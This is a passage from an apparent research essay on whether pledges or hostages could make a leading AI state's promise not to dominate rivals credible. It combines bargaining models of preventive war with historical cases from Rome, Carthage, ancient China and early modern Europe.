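Patell and Guest present this condition as a reason a signal can fail even if it would work when aims are fixed. But it matters only if the pledge is too small to restrain the changed government. A government that would gain 60 from domination and lose a pledge worth 60 has no reason to dominate, whether it was aggressive from the start or became so later.

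The rival's decision therefore depends on the chance that a future government would gain more from domination than it would lose with the pledge. Suppose the rival sees a 30% chance that a future government would gain more than 60, and a 10% chance that it would gain more than 100. The rival attacks if the pledge is worth 60, because the risk is 30%, but holds back if the pledge is worth 100, because the risk falls to 10%. A larger pledge can protect the rival against some changes of aim, although a new government may also care less about what was pledged.

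### How new strength erodes a pledge

A leader that has grown much stronger may be able to take its pledge back. The forces it would use to dominate another state could also seize the pledged assets from the holder, which lowers the chance of forfeiture. Patell and Guest answer that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed a breach, so the leader would have to strike the holder and the victim at the same time. That would make seizure harder, but only if the holder were willing to destroy valuable property while under attack by a much stronger state.

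Growing wealth would also make the loss easier to bear. Suppose the leader pledges assets it values at 80, more than the 60 it could gain from domination, and its economy then grows tenfold. If its government judges losses as a share of national income, losing the assets would now feel like a loss of 8. If the leader also has an even chance of recovering them by force, the expected loss is 4. The original pledge would have to be fifteen times as large to deter the leader.

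Rulers who gave hostages after a defeat also sometimes recovered their strength, but a king who became richer did not necessarily love his son any less. A pledge of money more easily loses its importance to a giver who grows richer, so the paper suggests pledging things that AI could not make abundant, or adding to the pledge as the economy grows.

Greater wealth should also reduce part of the temptation. A country whose economy has grown tenfold has less use for its neighbours' money, just as it would miss its own deposit less. It may still want to control those neighbours or remove a possible threat, and these motives could grow as domination became easier. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it after it gained a decisive advantage, because ordinary international pressure would no longer apply.

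Giving away some of the sources of new strength may be more promising. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to do this if it would otherwise be attacked. In the classical European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. A leading AI state could similarly pledge things it needs in order to dominate. Forfeiting them would impose a loss and also reduce what the state gained by breaking its promise. The pledge would stop working once the state could build replacements.

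### Rivals that are unsure, and states that cannot strike

The conditions above are demanding partly because the model assumes the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest point out that a rival unsure of that advantage needs less reassurance.

Suppose the rival puts the chance that domination is possible at 80%, the chance that the leader would acquire the means at 80%, and the chance that the leader would use them at 40%. The overall risk is 25.6%, which is above the 20% limit, so the rival attacks. A pledge that lowered the chance of use to 30% would reduce the risk to 19.2% and prevent the war. If the rival instead put each of the first two chances at 50%, the risk would be 10% and it would not attack even without a pledge.

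This is a good answer for a rival whose only alternative is a terrible war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that any rival would strike early: policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction, cyberattacks might not be enough, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. But it adds that a state might run the risk anyway, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence and, if so, about a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months. Together those figures imply about a 42% chance of both, though the actions he considers range from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes.

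Fearon himself now doubts that AI could make a nuclear state vulnerable to a disarming strike. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he notes that nobody could test such a strike in advance, and that the target could add decoys, hide submarines or smuggle weapons into the attacker's territory. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still start a war.

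In the model, the leader posts a pledge only because the rival would otherwise attack, so the leader has no reason to offer one to a forgoing state too weak to attack. That state can still refuse the bargain, and the same reasoning then applies with different losses. If signing would bring it benefits worth 5 and domination would mean a loss of 100, it should sign only if doing so raises the chance of domination by no more than 5 percentage points.

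The rival that was considering war could tolerate a 20% risk. A state loses much less by refusing an agreement than by fighting, so a state that would forgo its own AI programme may need more reassurance than a nuclear rival does, if that programme would have given it some protection. If the programme was too small to protect it anyway, signing adds little danger, and the state might accept the benefits without a pledge.

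The leader's incentive also changes, because it would gain other states' restraint instead of avoiding a war. If that restraint is worth only 5 to the leader, it won't give up more than 5 that it cannot recover. It might still post a much larger returnable pledge if it intends to keep its promise and trusts the holder, because it would expect to get the pledge back.

### If the shift is gradual

The model also assumes that the leader acquires its whole advantage at once. Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that this is unlikely. He expects superintelligence (AI that performs thousands of functions as well as people or far better) to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields long before others. Validating new discoveries and manufacturing new goods could still take years. On this view, no single moment would give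 one state the chance to impose absolute control. Mazarr concedes that leaders who expected a sudden advantage might still act on that belief, but in February 2026 he saw little sign that American or Chinese officials did.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements of the opposite view, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI began to improve itself rapidly. Mazarr's points about factories and testing are a good reason to expect some delay between an advance in AI and its military use, but they are weaker for cyberattacks and influence campaigns, which need little manufacturing.

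Even a gradual shift would not remove the commitment problem. Suppose that, in the example of the two states dividing 100 a year, the rising state's chance of winning took ten years to climb from 30% to 80%. If it compensated its rival by handing over the entire 100 in each of those years, it would take until the thirty-third year for the rival to be worse off than if it had fought at the outset. Under the sudden shift, it took until the fourth. A rival that cares enough about the distant future might still fight at once, or it might accept the payments for a while and fight before it became too weak. Krainin (2015) found that slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay.

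The weaker state can also lose its independence without a war. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which each piece of territory that one state concedes makes the other slightly stronger. As long as each concession shifts the balance only a little, the two never fight, and the stronger state makes a series of demands that the weaker one is just willing to accept. A leader in AI could do the same to a forgoing state, making demands that are each too small to justify forfeiture of the whole pledge. To guard against this, the holder would need to be able to declare parts of the pledge forfeit, and the leader would have to keep adding to the pledge as its own strength grew.

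## Ancient cases: Rome, Carthage and the Chinese states

In 321 BC two Roman consuls marched their army into a valley near Caudium, in southern Italy, and found both ends blocked. The Samnites, a mountain people at war with Rome, held the heights. According to Livy's *The History of Rome*, the Samnite commander, Gaius Pontius, asked his elderly father Herennius what to do. Herennius first advised letting the Romans go unharmed and then, when asked again, killing them all. He explained that kindness might win a lasting friendship and a massacre would cripple Rome for generations, but humiliating the soldiers and releasing them would do neither.

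Pontius humiliated the Romans and released them. They gave up their weapons, walked half-naked under a yoke, and promised to leave Samnite territory and withdraw their colonists. The officers swore to these terms, and 600 horsemen from noble families stayed behind as hostages, to be killed if Rome broke the agreement.

The Samnites were stronger only while the Roman army was in the valley. Releasing it shifted power to Rome, so to secure the treaty, the 600 hostages had to be worth more to Rome than anything it could gain by fighting again.

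### What became of the 600

In Livy's account, Rome did not value the hostages enough to keep the peace. Spurius Postumius, one of the defeated consuls, told the Senate that the Roman people had never approved the terms, so only the officers who had sworn to them were bound. He proposed handing over those officers, including himself, and going back to war. A Roman priest delivered them in bonds to Pontius, the Samnite commander. Postumius then kneed the priest and declared that he now belonged to the Samnites, so the assault gave Rome a new grievance against them.

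Pontius refused to take the officers. He said that if Rome didn't want the peace, it should put its legions back in the valley. His refusal makes sense, because accepting the officers might have released Rome from its obligation in exchange for a few lives, when the Samnites had given up the chance to destroy an army.

The Samnites didn't kill the 600 horsemen either. They held them at Luceria, which the Romans besieged the following year. When Roman soldiers stormed the Samnite camp outside the town, the consuls stopped the killing by warning that the enemy might take revenge on the hostages. Later the starving garrison offered to return the hostages if the Romans lifted the siege. The consul Papirius refused, sent 7,000 Samnites under the yoke and recovered the hostages alive. The hostages had failed to secure the peace, but they gave the Samnites some protection after it collapsed.

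Historians doubt most of this sequel. Livy was born in 59 BC, more than 250 years after the events. *The Pax Caudina* (Salmon, 1929) calls the Roman campaign a "fictitious Revenge Expedition". It notes that an earlier scholar, Heinrich Nissen, had found many details of Rome's bad faith that matched a later disaster at Numantia, in Spain, where a Roman consul surrendered in 137 BC and the Senate rejected his treaty and handed him over to the enemy. Nissen nevertheless accepted Livy's story.

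Stephen Oakley, a modern commentator on Livy quoted in Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic*, thinks much of the campaign "verges on fantasy". He sees no reliable evidence of any fighting between Rome and the Samnites in 320 BC, and no reason to believe that Rome broke or repudiated the agreement. Roman writers had an obvious motive for following a crushing defeat with a great victory. Livy's version of the Senate debate is also odd, because neither Postumius nor the tribunes who opposed him mention the 600 young nobles whose lives depended on the outcome.

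Livy rejected the common belief, shared by other writers, that the consuls had made a formal treaty. This was partly because he thought a treaty would have needed no hostages, since its oath already called on Jupiter to strike whichever people broke it. That argument is weak, because Rome's later treaties with Carthage, Antiochus and the Aetolians, which Thijs lists, all had hostage clauses. The ancient summary of Livy's ninth book, in Livius' *Livy, Periochae 6-10*, calls the agreement a treaty.

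If Oakley is right, the hostages probably went home at some point, though nobody knows when. Key to Umbria also quotes Timothy Cornell, who thinks open fighting had stopped by 318 BC because of either the original treaty or a later truce. Salmon dated the renewal of the war to 315 BC. The 600 hostages could therefore be an example of a pledge that failed within a year, or of one that helped keep the peace for several years.

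### Syrian princes in Rome

Rome usually held the hostages. After it defeated Antiochus III, whose Seleucid kingdom stretched from Asia Minor to Iran, it demanded that he withdraw from Europe and from Asia Minor as far as the Taurus mountains. According to Appian's *Syrian Wars*, he also had to surrender his elephants, limit his fleet, pay 15,000 talents, most of it over twelve years, and give twenty hostages. The Roman consul would choose them, which made it harder for the king to send people he didn't mind losing. The treaty of Apamea confirmed the peace in 188 BC, and the hostages in Rome included one of the king's sons, also called Antiochus.

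Antiochus III died in 187 BC and his elder son, Seleucus IV, became king. The hostage in Rome was now the king's brother and a possible rival. Seleucus later got him back by sending his son Demetrius in his place, which probably gave Rome a more valuable pledge. But in 175 BC a minister murdered Seleucus, and the former hostage took the throne as Antiochus IV. Demetrius was now security for the promises of his uncle, who had reason to want him kept in Rome because Demetrius also had a claim to the throne.

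In the terms of the earlier models, *K*, the value of the pledge to its giver, had fallen below zero, since killing Demetrius would have helped the king. But Rome could still threaten to release him, so a king in Syria who displeased the Senate risked having it send home a rival with a better claim to the throne. The treaty exempted the king's son from regular replacement, and his value as a hostage depended more than any other's on who was king.

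The pledge does not seem to have reassured Rome much. Rome still suspected Antiochus IV and sent envoys to find out whether he was preparing for war. When Antiochus died in 164 BC, his heir was nine years old, and Demetrius asked the Senate to release him. Many people thought his detention unjust, because he had been held as security for his father, who was long dead. The Senate refused, apparently because a child on the Syrian throne suited it better. By then the Seleucids had more warships and elephants than the treaty allowed. Rome sent commissioners to burn the ships and cripple the elephants, but it did not harm Demetrius.

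Demetrius escaped by sea in 162 BC, seized the throne and had his young cousin killed. The main account comes from the Greek historian Polybius, who was also detained in Italy and helped plan the escape.

Rome sometimes treated hostages as possible future kings, and Joel Allen's general account of Roman hostages describes them as guests and pupils as well as collateral. An earlier case involved another Demetrius, the younger son of Philip V of Macedon. Rome released him because Philip had helped it against Antiochus III, and Walker calls him the first historical hostage whom the Romans restored. Leading Romans later favoured him. His brother Perseus persuaded their father that Rome meant to put Demetrius on the Macedonian throne, and Philip had him killed in 180 BC. It's unclear whether the Senate had any such plan, but the suspicion alone made a returned hostage dangerous to the family that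 had given him.

### Carthage hands over its children

In 149 BC Rome demanded hostages from Carthage, although Rome's own promise was the one that most needed security. Carthage had just lost an army to Masinissa, the neighbouring king of Numidia and an ally of Rome, and it had no allies, mercenaries or stores for a siege. A Roman fleet had already sailed. According to Appian's *Punic Wars*, the Senate offered to let Carthage keep its freedom, autonomy and African lands if it delivered 300 children of its noblest families to the consuls in Sicily within thirty days and obeyed the consuls' orders "in other respects".

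Appian writes that the Carthaginians were suspicious because Rome gave no security for the children's return. They sent the children anyway, ahead of the deadline, while mothers clung to the ships and tore at the ropes. Corvinus' *The Third Punic War* (2018) notes that the envoys had already offered Rome unconditional surrender, so Carthage had little left to bargain with.

The consuls then crossed to Africa. According to Appian, Carthaginian envoys reminded them that the city had sent the hostages and that the Senate had promised in return to leave it free under its own laws. The consuls demanded all the city's weapons. After Carthage handed them over, the consuls ordered its people to abandon the city and settle about ten miles inland. In Appian's account, one of the consuls argued that Rome had promised freedom to the Carthaginians, not to the ground they lived on.

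The children were security for Carthage's obedience. They did not bind Rome, which lost nothing by adding demands and could punish Carthage for refusing them. To make its promise believable, Rome would have had to give Carthage or a neutral party something of its own to hold. A forgoing state that opened its data centres to the leader's inspectors and received nothing similar in return would be in Carthage's position.

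In the end, holding 300 Carthaginian children didn't make Carthage obey either. The city asked for a truce to send another embassy to Rome, and when the consuls refused, it decided to fight. Appian says that men and women turned the temples into workshops and made 100 shields and 300 swords a day. The Romans destroyed the city three years later. Rome had demanded so much that Carthage chose to fight even though it would probably lose the children. A holder can use a pledge to extract more than the giver originally promised, but only until the giver would rather lose the pledge than comply.

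### Exchanges between rulers

If one-sided hostages leave the holder free to cheat, an obvious remedy is for both sides to give them. The best-known Chinese case is an exchange between the Zhou king and Zheng, a state that in theory owed him obedience. By the eighth century BC the Zhou kings had more prestige than power, and the ruler of Zheng, Duke Zhuang, was also the king's chief minister. *Yin Gong*, a chapter of the chronicle *Zuo Commentary*, records the exchange under 720 BC.

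King Ping of Zhou had begun to favour the ruler of Guo. When the duke of Zheng complained, the king denied it, and to settle the matter they exchanged sons as hostages. Prince Hu of Zhou went to Zheng, and the duke's heir went to the royal court. Then the king died, and the court prepared to give the duke's office to the ruler of Guo after all. Zheng's soldiers raided the royal lands twice that year and carried off the harvest, and relations broke down.

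The chronicle gives its verdict through an unnamed "gentleman", who says that hostages are useless when good faith does not come from within. 5000yan's *言不由衷 (Words from the Heart)* traces a Chinese idiom for insincere speech to this passage. The gentleman adds that two states that dealt with each other sincerely and with proper ceremony would not need hostages. If both claims are right, hostages would add nothing, whether or not the states trusted each other.

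That goes too far, since a pledge can restrain even someone with no good faith if he would lose enough by cheating. The exchange had more specific weaknesses. The king had denied planning anything, so it's unclear exactly what he had promised. He then died, and his grandson and successor may have cared less about a prince held in Zheng.

The exchange may also have made each side reluctant to harm the hostage it held. If the court had harmed the duke's heir over some stolen grain, it would have endangered its own prince and started a war with a neighbour it had reason to fear. Zheng defeated a royal army that attacked it in 707 BC. The chronicle places the heir at the royal court in 716 BC, when the ruler of Chen proposed a marriage for him, and he later succeeded his father. If he had been there since the exchange, the duke raided the king's fields while the court held his son, and went unpunished.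 A mutual pledge might deter an invasion but not smaller breaches.

A Macedonian case shows how a mutual exchange of hostages can leave a gap even when the parties plan it carefully. In 168 BC King Perseus of Macedon, who had turned his father against Demetrius, was at war with Rome and wanted the help of Genthius, king of Illyria. Walker calls the surviving account of their agreement the fullest description of how a hostage exchange worked. Genthius swore an oath and sent his hostages. Perseus then swore his own oath, accepted the Illyrian hostages and sent Macedonian ones. He released the promised 300 talents to the Illyrian envoy only after these steps.

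This order limited what either king risked at each step. But Macedonians were to carry most of the money to Illyria, and Perseus told them to travel slowly. Genthius then arrested two Roman envoys and could no longer make peace with Rome. Perseus decided he no longer needed to pay and called the money back. Rome defeated both kings that year. The hostages did not stop Perseus from cheating an ally who had already given up his alternatives.

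### A hostage from the stronger state

Lien-sheng Yang's *Hostages in Chinese History* (1952) distinguishes exchanged hostages from those that only one side gave. The one-sided kind included princes whom foreign rulers sent to the imperial court and relatives whom officials and generals left with their own ruler. As in Rome, these hostages usually went from the weaker party to the stronger.

A famous exception is a prince of Qin, the most powerful of the Chinese states, who lived as a hostage in its rival Zhao in the third century BC. The historian Sima Qian, who wrote about 150 years later, says the prince was one of more than twenty sons of the Qin heir, by a consort out of favour. Qin attacked Zhao repeatedly while he was there. In 257 BC, with a Qin army besieging the capital, Zhao decided to kill the prince. A wealthy merchant, Lü Buwei, helped him bribe his guards, and he escaped to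 the Qin army. He later became king of Qin, and his son conquered Zhao and the remaining states and became the first emperor of China.

Qin's hostage in Zhao is the closest of these cases to a pledge by a leading AI state, because Qin was strong and growing stronger. Qin had risked little by sending a prince it hardly valued. Unlike the Samnites, Zhao was willing to kill its hostage, but it waited until Qin's army was at the walls, when Zhao's guards had good reason to take a bribe.

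### How far to trust the stories

Most of these accounts were written long after the events, to teach or persuade. Appian wrote about three centuries after the fall of Carthage. The *Zuo Commentary* was probably compiled in the fourth century BC, a similar length of time after King Ping, and tells the story of the exchange partly for its moral. Ancient historians also composed speeches for their characters, so the arguments Livy gives Postumius and Pontius are better evidence of what he thought about promises than of what anyone said in 320 BC.

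Later retellings add motives. In Feng Menglong's seventeenth-century novel *Chronicles of the Eastern Zhou Kingdoms*, the Zhou prince comes home from Zheng for his father's funeral and dies of grief, which gives the next king a personal grudge against the duke. This story does not appear in the *Zuo Commentary*.

The account of Carthage is more reliable than the account of the rescue at Luceria. Roman writers had good reason to invent the rescue, but much less reason to invent a story in which Rome took 300 children on a promise of freedom and then ordered their parents out of the city. The main events at Carthage also don't depend on Appian's speeches. This one secure case is enough to show that giving hostages does not always protect the giver from the holder.

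A single case can't show how often pledges worked, particularly because ancient writers favoured unusual cases. Even where a peace lasted, it's hard to know how much the hostages contributed. Antiochus III didn't fight Rome again after 188 BC, while his son was a hostage there, but he had also lost his elephants, most of his fleet and his lands in Asia Minor, and he died the following year.

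## Medieval and early modern European cases, 785 to 1748

By 785 Charlemagne, king of the Franks, had been fighting the pagan Saxons of northern Germany for thirteen years. Their most persistent leader, Widukind, had taken refuge beyond the river Elbe, in country the Franks did not control. Charlemagne learned that Widukind and a companion, Abbio, would surrender if their safety was guaranteed. According to Hodgkin's *The Conversion of the Saxons*, he sent a courtier named Amalwin across the river with a safe-conduct and hostages to back it. The two Saxons then travelled to Charlemagne's palace at Attigny, in northern France, and accepted baptism. Charlemagne became godfather to Widukind, who probably kept his estates.

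Charlemagne, the stronger ruler, gave the hostages in this case. Widukind had good reason to want more than a promise, because three years earlier Charlemagne had beheaded 4,500 Saxon rebels in a single day. But this one was easy to keep, so the hostages had to outweigh only a small temptation to break it. The promise covered one journey, anyone could see whether Charlemagne had broken it, and he had more to gain from baptising Widukind than from killing him.

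Nobody knows how many hostages there were or where they stayed while Widukind travelled. The University of Tübingen's *Abbi* reproduces an entry from annals compiled in about 805. The entry mentions the two Saxons' oath to follow the king but no hostages.

The Saxons had also given hostages to Charlemagne, with less success. They handed over twelve in 772 but invaded Hesse two years later, while he was in Italy. In 776 they gave him as many as he asked for, but in 778 they rose again. Hodgkin describes the Saxons as a loose confederation that could barely combine to defend itself. The raiders may have had no relatives among the hostages, in which case holding the hostages did nothing to restrain them.

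### Hostages for a safe journey

In 936 another powerful man, the French noble Hugh the Great, gave hostages for a safe journey. Eadgifu, the widow of a deposed French king, had fled to England with her son Louis because she feared Hugh and another noble, Heribert. When the French throne fell vacant, Hugh wanted Louis to take it. University of St Andrews' *Eadgifu, Louis IV, and Female Power* (2019) draws attention to a little-known chronicle in which Hugh and the Franks sent an archbishop to Eadgifu. The archbishop gave her hostages and an oath, and she let him take Louis back to France.

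The hostages secured Louis's return as a boy but did not protect him once he was king. Hugh imprisoned him in 945 and freed him the following year only in exchange for Laon, Louis's main stronghold.

In 1518 King Christian II of Denmark proposed peace with Sweden while contrary winds trapped him and his starving fleet off Stockholm. The Swedish regent sent him food and, because Christian claimed he wanted to come ashore, gave him seven noblemen as security for his safety. The Swedes were in the stronger position and had little to gain from harming him. As soon as the wind changed, Christian sailed for Denmark with all seven hostages. One of them, Gustav Vasa, later escaped, led a revolt against Danish rule and became king of Sweden.

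In all three cases the giver was the stronger party at the time and was promising something brief, which may be why he was willing to give hostages at all. Hostages also showed who was subordinate to whom, so a strong ruler who gave them for a long period risked looking like the one who had submitted. Bennett and Weikert describe how rulers paraded their hostages in public. In 1209 the king of Scots handed two of his daughters to King John of England, who kept them at his court as a sign of his power over Scotland.

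### The ransom of John II

In 1356 an English army captured King John II of France at the battle of Poitiers. A treaty drafted in 1358 set his ransom at four million écus (French gold coins). The French rejected a harsher version in 1359, and Edward III of England invaded but failed to take Reims. At Brétigny in 1360 he settled for three million écus, about £500,000, or roughly fifteen years of the English Crown's peacetime income. France also ceded a greatly enlarged Aquitaine, and Edward was to give up his claim to the French throne.

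The French were the weaker side and gave all the hostages. These included King John's brother and two of his sons, Louis of Anjou and John of Berry, along with the duke of Bourbon and many other nobles. Paris sent four citizens, and nineteen other towns sent two each. France was to pay 600,000 écus at the start and 400,000 a year after that. Edward released King John in October 1360, after receiving 400,000 of the initial 600,000.

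The payments soon fell behind, and the hostages faced years in England. In 1362 the four royal dukes negotiated their own release, offering Edward 200,000 écus and several castles. He let them move to Calais while they waited, and allowed them to leave the town for a few days at a time. In 1363 Louis of Anjou went to see his wife and refused to come back.

In January 1364 his father, John, voluntarily returned to London as a prisoner, which none of the models would predict. He died there in April. The usual explanation for his return is that his son's flight had dishonoured him, though he may also have hoped to negotiate easier terms for a ransom he could not pay on time. Either way, John took the place of the hostage who had fled. Edward could hardly have counted on this, since few kings would have done it.

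Edward kept the other hostages after John's death, but he continued to make private bargains with them. In 1367 the family of Guy of Blois won his release by giving up the county of Soissons, which went to Enguerrand de Coucy, another French hostage, who had married Edward's daughter. Each of these deals enriched Edward or his family and left him with less security for the treaty.

The new French king, Charles V, reasserted his authority over Aquitaine and went back to war in 1369. By then many of the hostages had died, bought their release or gone home on leave. France never paid the full ransom. The hostages had helped bring in much of it, but did not stop a stronger French government from trying to recover the land.

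### Two princes for Burgundy

Francis I of France made a similar bargain in 1526 but behaved differently from John. The army of Charles V, Holy Roman Emperor and king of Spain, had captured him at Pavia, in Italy, the previous year. Charles wanted the duchy of Burgundy, which his great-grandfather had ruled and the French crown had taken over in 1477. Francis argued that he could not hand it over from a Spanish prison, because only a king present in France could persuade his subjects to accept the loss.

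Under the Treaty of Madrid, signed on 14 January 1526, Francis promised to deliver Burgundy within six weeks of his release. He also renounced his claims in Italy and his rights over Flanders and Artois, and agreed to marry the emperor's sister Eleanor. If he failed to carry out the treaty, he was to return to prison. As security, Charles let the French choose between sending the king's two eldest sons and sending the eldest son with twelve of the leading men in the kingdom, including its best commanders.

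Louise of Savoy, the king's mother, was governing France in his absence and chose to send the two boys. On 17 March, boats carried Francis and his sons past each other on the Bidasoa, the river between France and Spain. The dauphin, the heir to the throne, had just turned eight, and his brother Henry was six.

Francis was the weaker party when he made the promise, but the exchange changed that. Once he was across the river, he again had an army, a treasury and possible allies, while Charles held two children as hostages. Charles had given up his main advantage before Francis had to keep his promise, as the Samnites had when they let the Roman army out of the valley at Caudium.

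Francis had never meant to keep the treaty. Before signing, he had secretly declared in front of witnesses that any promise he made under duress would be void. Once free, he refused to deliver Burgundy, and in May he joined the Pope, Venice and other Italian powers in the League of Cognac, an alliance against Charles. He argued that a prisoner's promise did not bind him, and that he had no right to give away part of the kingdom without its consent. Representatives of Burgundy announced that they wished to remain French.

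The argument about consent was convenient but not absurd. A century later Grotius wrote, in *On the Public Faith, by Which War is Concluded*, that a ruler could give up part of his territory only if both the whole people and the people of that part agreed. If Charles had taken the argument seriously, he could have demanded that the French assemblies ratify the treaty before he released the king. Holding hostages lets the receiver punish a giver who won't keep his promise, but it helps little if the giver lacks the power to keep it.

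Charles moved the princes to more secure castles, took away their French attendants and kept them in harsher conditions, but he did not kill them or formally threaten to. A French official who visited them in 1529 found them in a bare, dark room, and the dauphin had trouble speaking French. Their father knew they were suffering, but he still offered money for them rather than give up Burgundy.

Disease destroyed Francis's army outside Naples in 1528, and Charles's troops defeated another French force in Italy in 1529. That summer Louise of Savoy and Charles's aunt, Margaret of Austria, negotiated the Treaty of Cambrai. Charles stopped demanding Burgundy but reserved his legal claim to it, and Francis agreed to pay two million gold crowns for his sons' release. He had to pay 1.2 million of this in coin. He covered the rest by taking over Charles's debts to Henry VIII of England and assigning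 Charles income from land.

The Spanish tested the coins for months and made the French add about 40,000 crowns because some of the gold was below standard. On 1 July 1530, after more than four years as hostages, the princes crossed the Bidasoa while the gold was carried across in the other direction.

| What Charles wanted | Promise at Madrid, 1526 | Outcome by July 1530 |
|---|---|---|
| Burgundy | Delivery within six weeks | Francis kept it |
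| No French claims in Italy | Renounced | Francis fought there again, lost, and renounced them again |
| French rights over Flanders and Artois | Renounced | Renounced again at Cambrai |
| Marriage of Francis to Eleanor | Promised | Eleanor came to France with the princes, and the wedding followed within days |
| A cash ransom | None | Two million crowns, 1.2 million of it in coin |

The earlier condition for a pledge to work, *pK* > *G*, explains both why the pledge failed and why Francis paid the ransom. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping Burgundy was worth 10 to Francis and having his sons back was worth 6. He would break his promise even if he was certain to lose his sons for years, because 10 is more than 6. But he would pay up to 6 to recover them. If the ransom cost him 4, he came out ahead by 2, and Charles received a large sum for two boys he had no use for.

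Charles could collect a ransom only because the boys were still alive. Francis paid him more for them than many towns were worth, so a hostage can repay the victim of a breach. Vattel's point that a hostage does not do so holds when the hostage is dead or nobody wants to buy him back. A holder who can sell the pledge back to the giver also has an easier choice than one who can only destroy it.

It's harder to say how much the hostages influenced the terms of Cambrai. Charles's victories in Italy explain why Francis renounced his claims there again, and he might have done so without hostages. But Charles had not conquered Burgundy or invaded France successfully, so the two million crowns look like ransom for the princes. Charles also needed money and wanted to be free to deal with the Ottoman Turks and the German Protestants, which made him readier to accept cash.

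Charles may have made his worst mistake in 1526 by offering a choice of hostages. One of the twelve men on his alternative list, the viscount of Lautrec, commanded the French army that marched on Naples in 1527. If Charles had insisted on the commanders, Francis would have found it harder to fight him. A pledge can take away the giver's means of breaking the promise as well as hurt him. Louise, who sent a second grandson and kept the generals, seems to have understood this better than Charles did.

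Once Charles had returned the princes, he had no security for the rest of the Treaty of Cambrai. By 1536 he and Francis were at war again, with Milan still in dispute. The hostages had secured a single payment, but they could not secure an open-ended promise to stay out of Italy. A promise never to dominate another state is more like the promise about Italy than the payment. If the leader values domination more than what it pledged, the dominated state may be able to sell the pledge back, but it will already have lost its independence.

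Charles held real princes, but the Swiss received hostages of little value from France in 1513. Their army had besieged Dijon, the capital of Burgundy, and the outmatched French commander, La Trémoille, signed a treaty to make it leave. By Vattel's account, he promised 600,000 crowns, the surrender of French claims to Milan, and four of the city's leading citizens as hostages, but sent men of the lowest rank instead. The Swiss went home, and Louis XII, the French king, who did not mind losing the four hostages, refused to ratify the treaty.

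### The towns that England held

In 1585 the Dutch rebels against Spain pledged towns instead of people. In the Treaty of Nonsuch, Elizabeth I of England agreed to send them 6,400 foot soldiers and 1,000 cavalry. She also promised 600,000 florins a year, about a quarter of what the revolt cost. The Dutch were to repay her after the war. As security, they let English troops garrison Flushing and Brill, two ports that controlled the sea routes into the Netherlands, and Rammekens, a nearby fort. People called these the cautionary towns, "caution" being an old word for security.

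The weaker side gave this pledge too, but both sides benefited while England held the towns. The Dutch wanted English garrisons there to help keep out the Spanish. Elizabeth wanted to deny Spain the ports from which it could most easily invade England. The towns also gave her a base from which to protect her interests if the rebels made a separate peace.

The Dutch still took a serious risk, since England might have traded the towns to Spain. They were alarmed when Elizabeth opened peace talks with the Spanish in the late 1580s. In 1604 her successor, James I, made peace with Spain, and the Spanish asked for the towns. James replied that his agreements with the Dutch did not allow him to give the towns to anyone else. He probably also saw that Flushing would threaten England if Spain held it, so it's unclear how much his refusal was due to good faith.

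By then the Dutch were becoming the leading commercial power in Europe, and in 1609 they agreed a twelve-year truce with Spain. James was short of money, and the garrisons cost him much of what the Dutch repaid. In 1616 he gave up the towns for about £250,000, well under half of what the Dutch still owed.

This is one of the few cases in which the giver became much stronger while the pledge was in force. The Dutch could probably have made the English position in the towns very difficult, but instead of trying to retake the towns by force, they bought them back cheaply from a holder that was tired of paying for them. The Dutch still had reason to want English friendship, because the truce with Spain was due to end in 1621. A state with a decisive advantage would need the holder's goodwill less, but it could still exploit the holder's need for cash. Anyone designing a long-lasting pledge would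 have to make sure the holder could afford to keep it.

Other pledged territory was never returned. The dukes of Savoy mortgaged Vaud, a region north of Lake Geneva, to the Swiss cantons of Bern and Fribourg. Vattel says that the cantons, having received no payment, took possession by force and kept the land for good when the duke fought back. He thought they were entitled to it as compensation for the debt and the war. Enforcing a pledge was evidently hard to distinguish from conquering a neighbour, and the Swiss themselves judged which they were doing.

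### Two peers in Paris

The last well-known European treaty hostages went to France in 1748. New England troops, helped by a British fleet, had captured the French fortress of Louisbourg and the rest of Cape Breton Island, in what is now Canada, in 1745. Meanwhile the French had overrun most of the Austrian Netherlands, roughly modern Belgium. In the Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle, the two sides agreed to return what they had taken.

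French troops could leave the Netherlands within weeks, but orders had to cross the Atlantic before Britain could hand over Cape Breton, so France would have to carry out its side first and trust Britain to follow. The treaty therefore required Britain to send two people of high rank to France, where they would stay until news arrived that Britain had restored the island and any conquests in the East Indies.

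Neither Britain nor France had defeated the other, so this was a pledge between rough equals. Only Britain gave hostages, because its side of the treaty would take longer to carry out. Two peers went to Paris, where they lived at court on their word of honour. Vattel remarked that they were more like ministers of their country than hostages. Britain returned the island in 1749 and the peers went home.

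The hostages probably made little difference. If Britain had kept Louisbourg, the French could have detained two noblemen in some comfort, which would have troubled the British government far less than a new war. The arrangement may have worked better as a public sign that Britain accepted its obligation. Many people in Britain resented it because they thought sending hostages was humiliating for a country that had not lost the war. New Englanders were angry that their conquest was going back to France at all.

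### The rules in Grotius and Vattel

The jurists who wrote about hostages tried to limit what a holder could do to them. In *On the Right of Killing an Enemy in Lawful War*, Grotius collected ancient precedents for killing hostages, including cases in which the Thessalians killed 250 and the Romans killed 300. He called such acts lawful only in the sense that custom left them unpunished.

Grotius explained why such killings were still wrong in *The Right of Killing Enemies, in Just War*, a later chapter of the same treatise. People had once believed that a man owned his life as he owned his goods, and so could give the state the right to pledge it for a treaty. Grotius replied that God had reserved the disposal of human life to himself. A man therefore had no such right to give, and the state could not pledge his life. Vattel relied on much the same argument when he limited the pledge to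 the hostage's liberty.

Both men held that the hostage must go free once the giver had kept the promise. They disagreed about whether the holder could then detain him over some other quarrel. Grotius said the holder could not keep him as a hostage for anything beyond the original promise, but could detain him as an ordinary subject of a ruler who owed a debt or had broken faith elsewhere, unless the treaty ruled this out.

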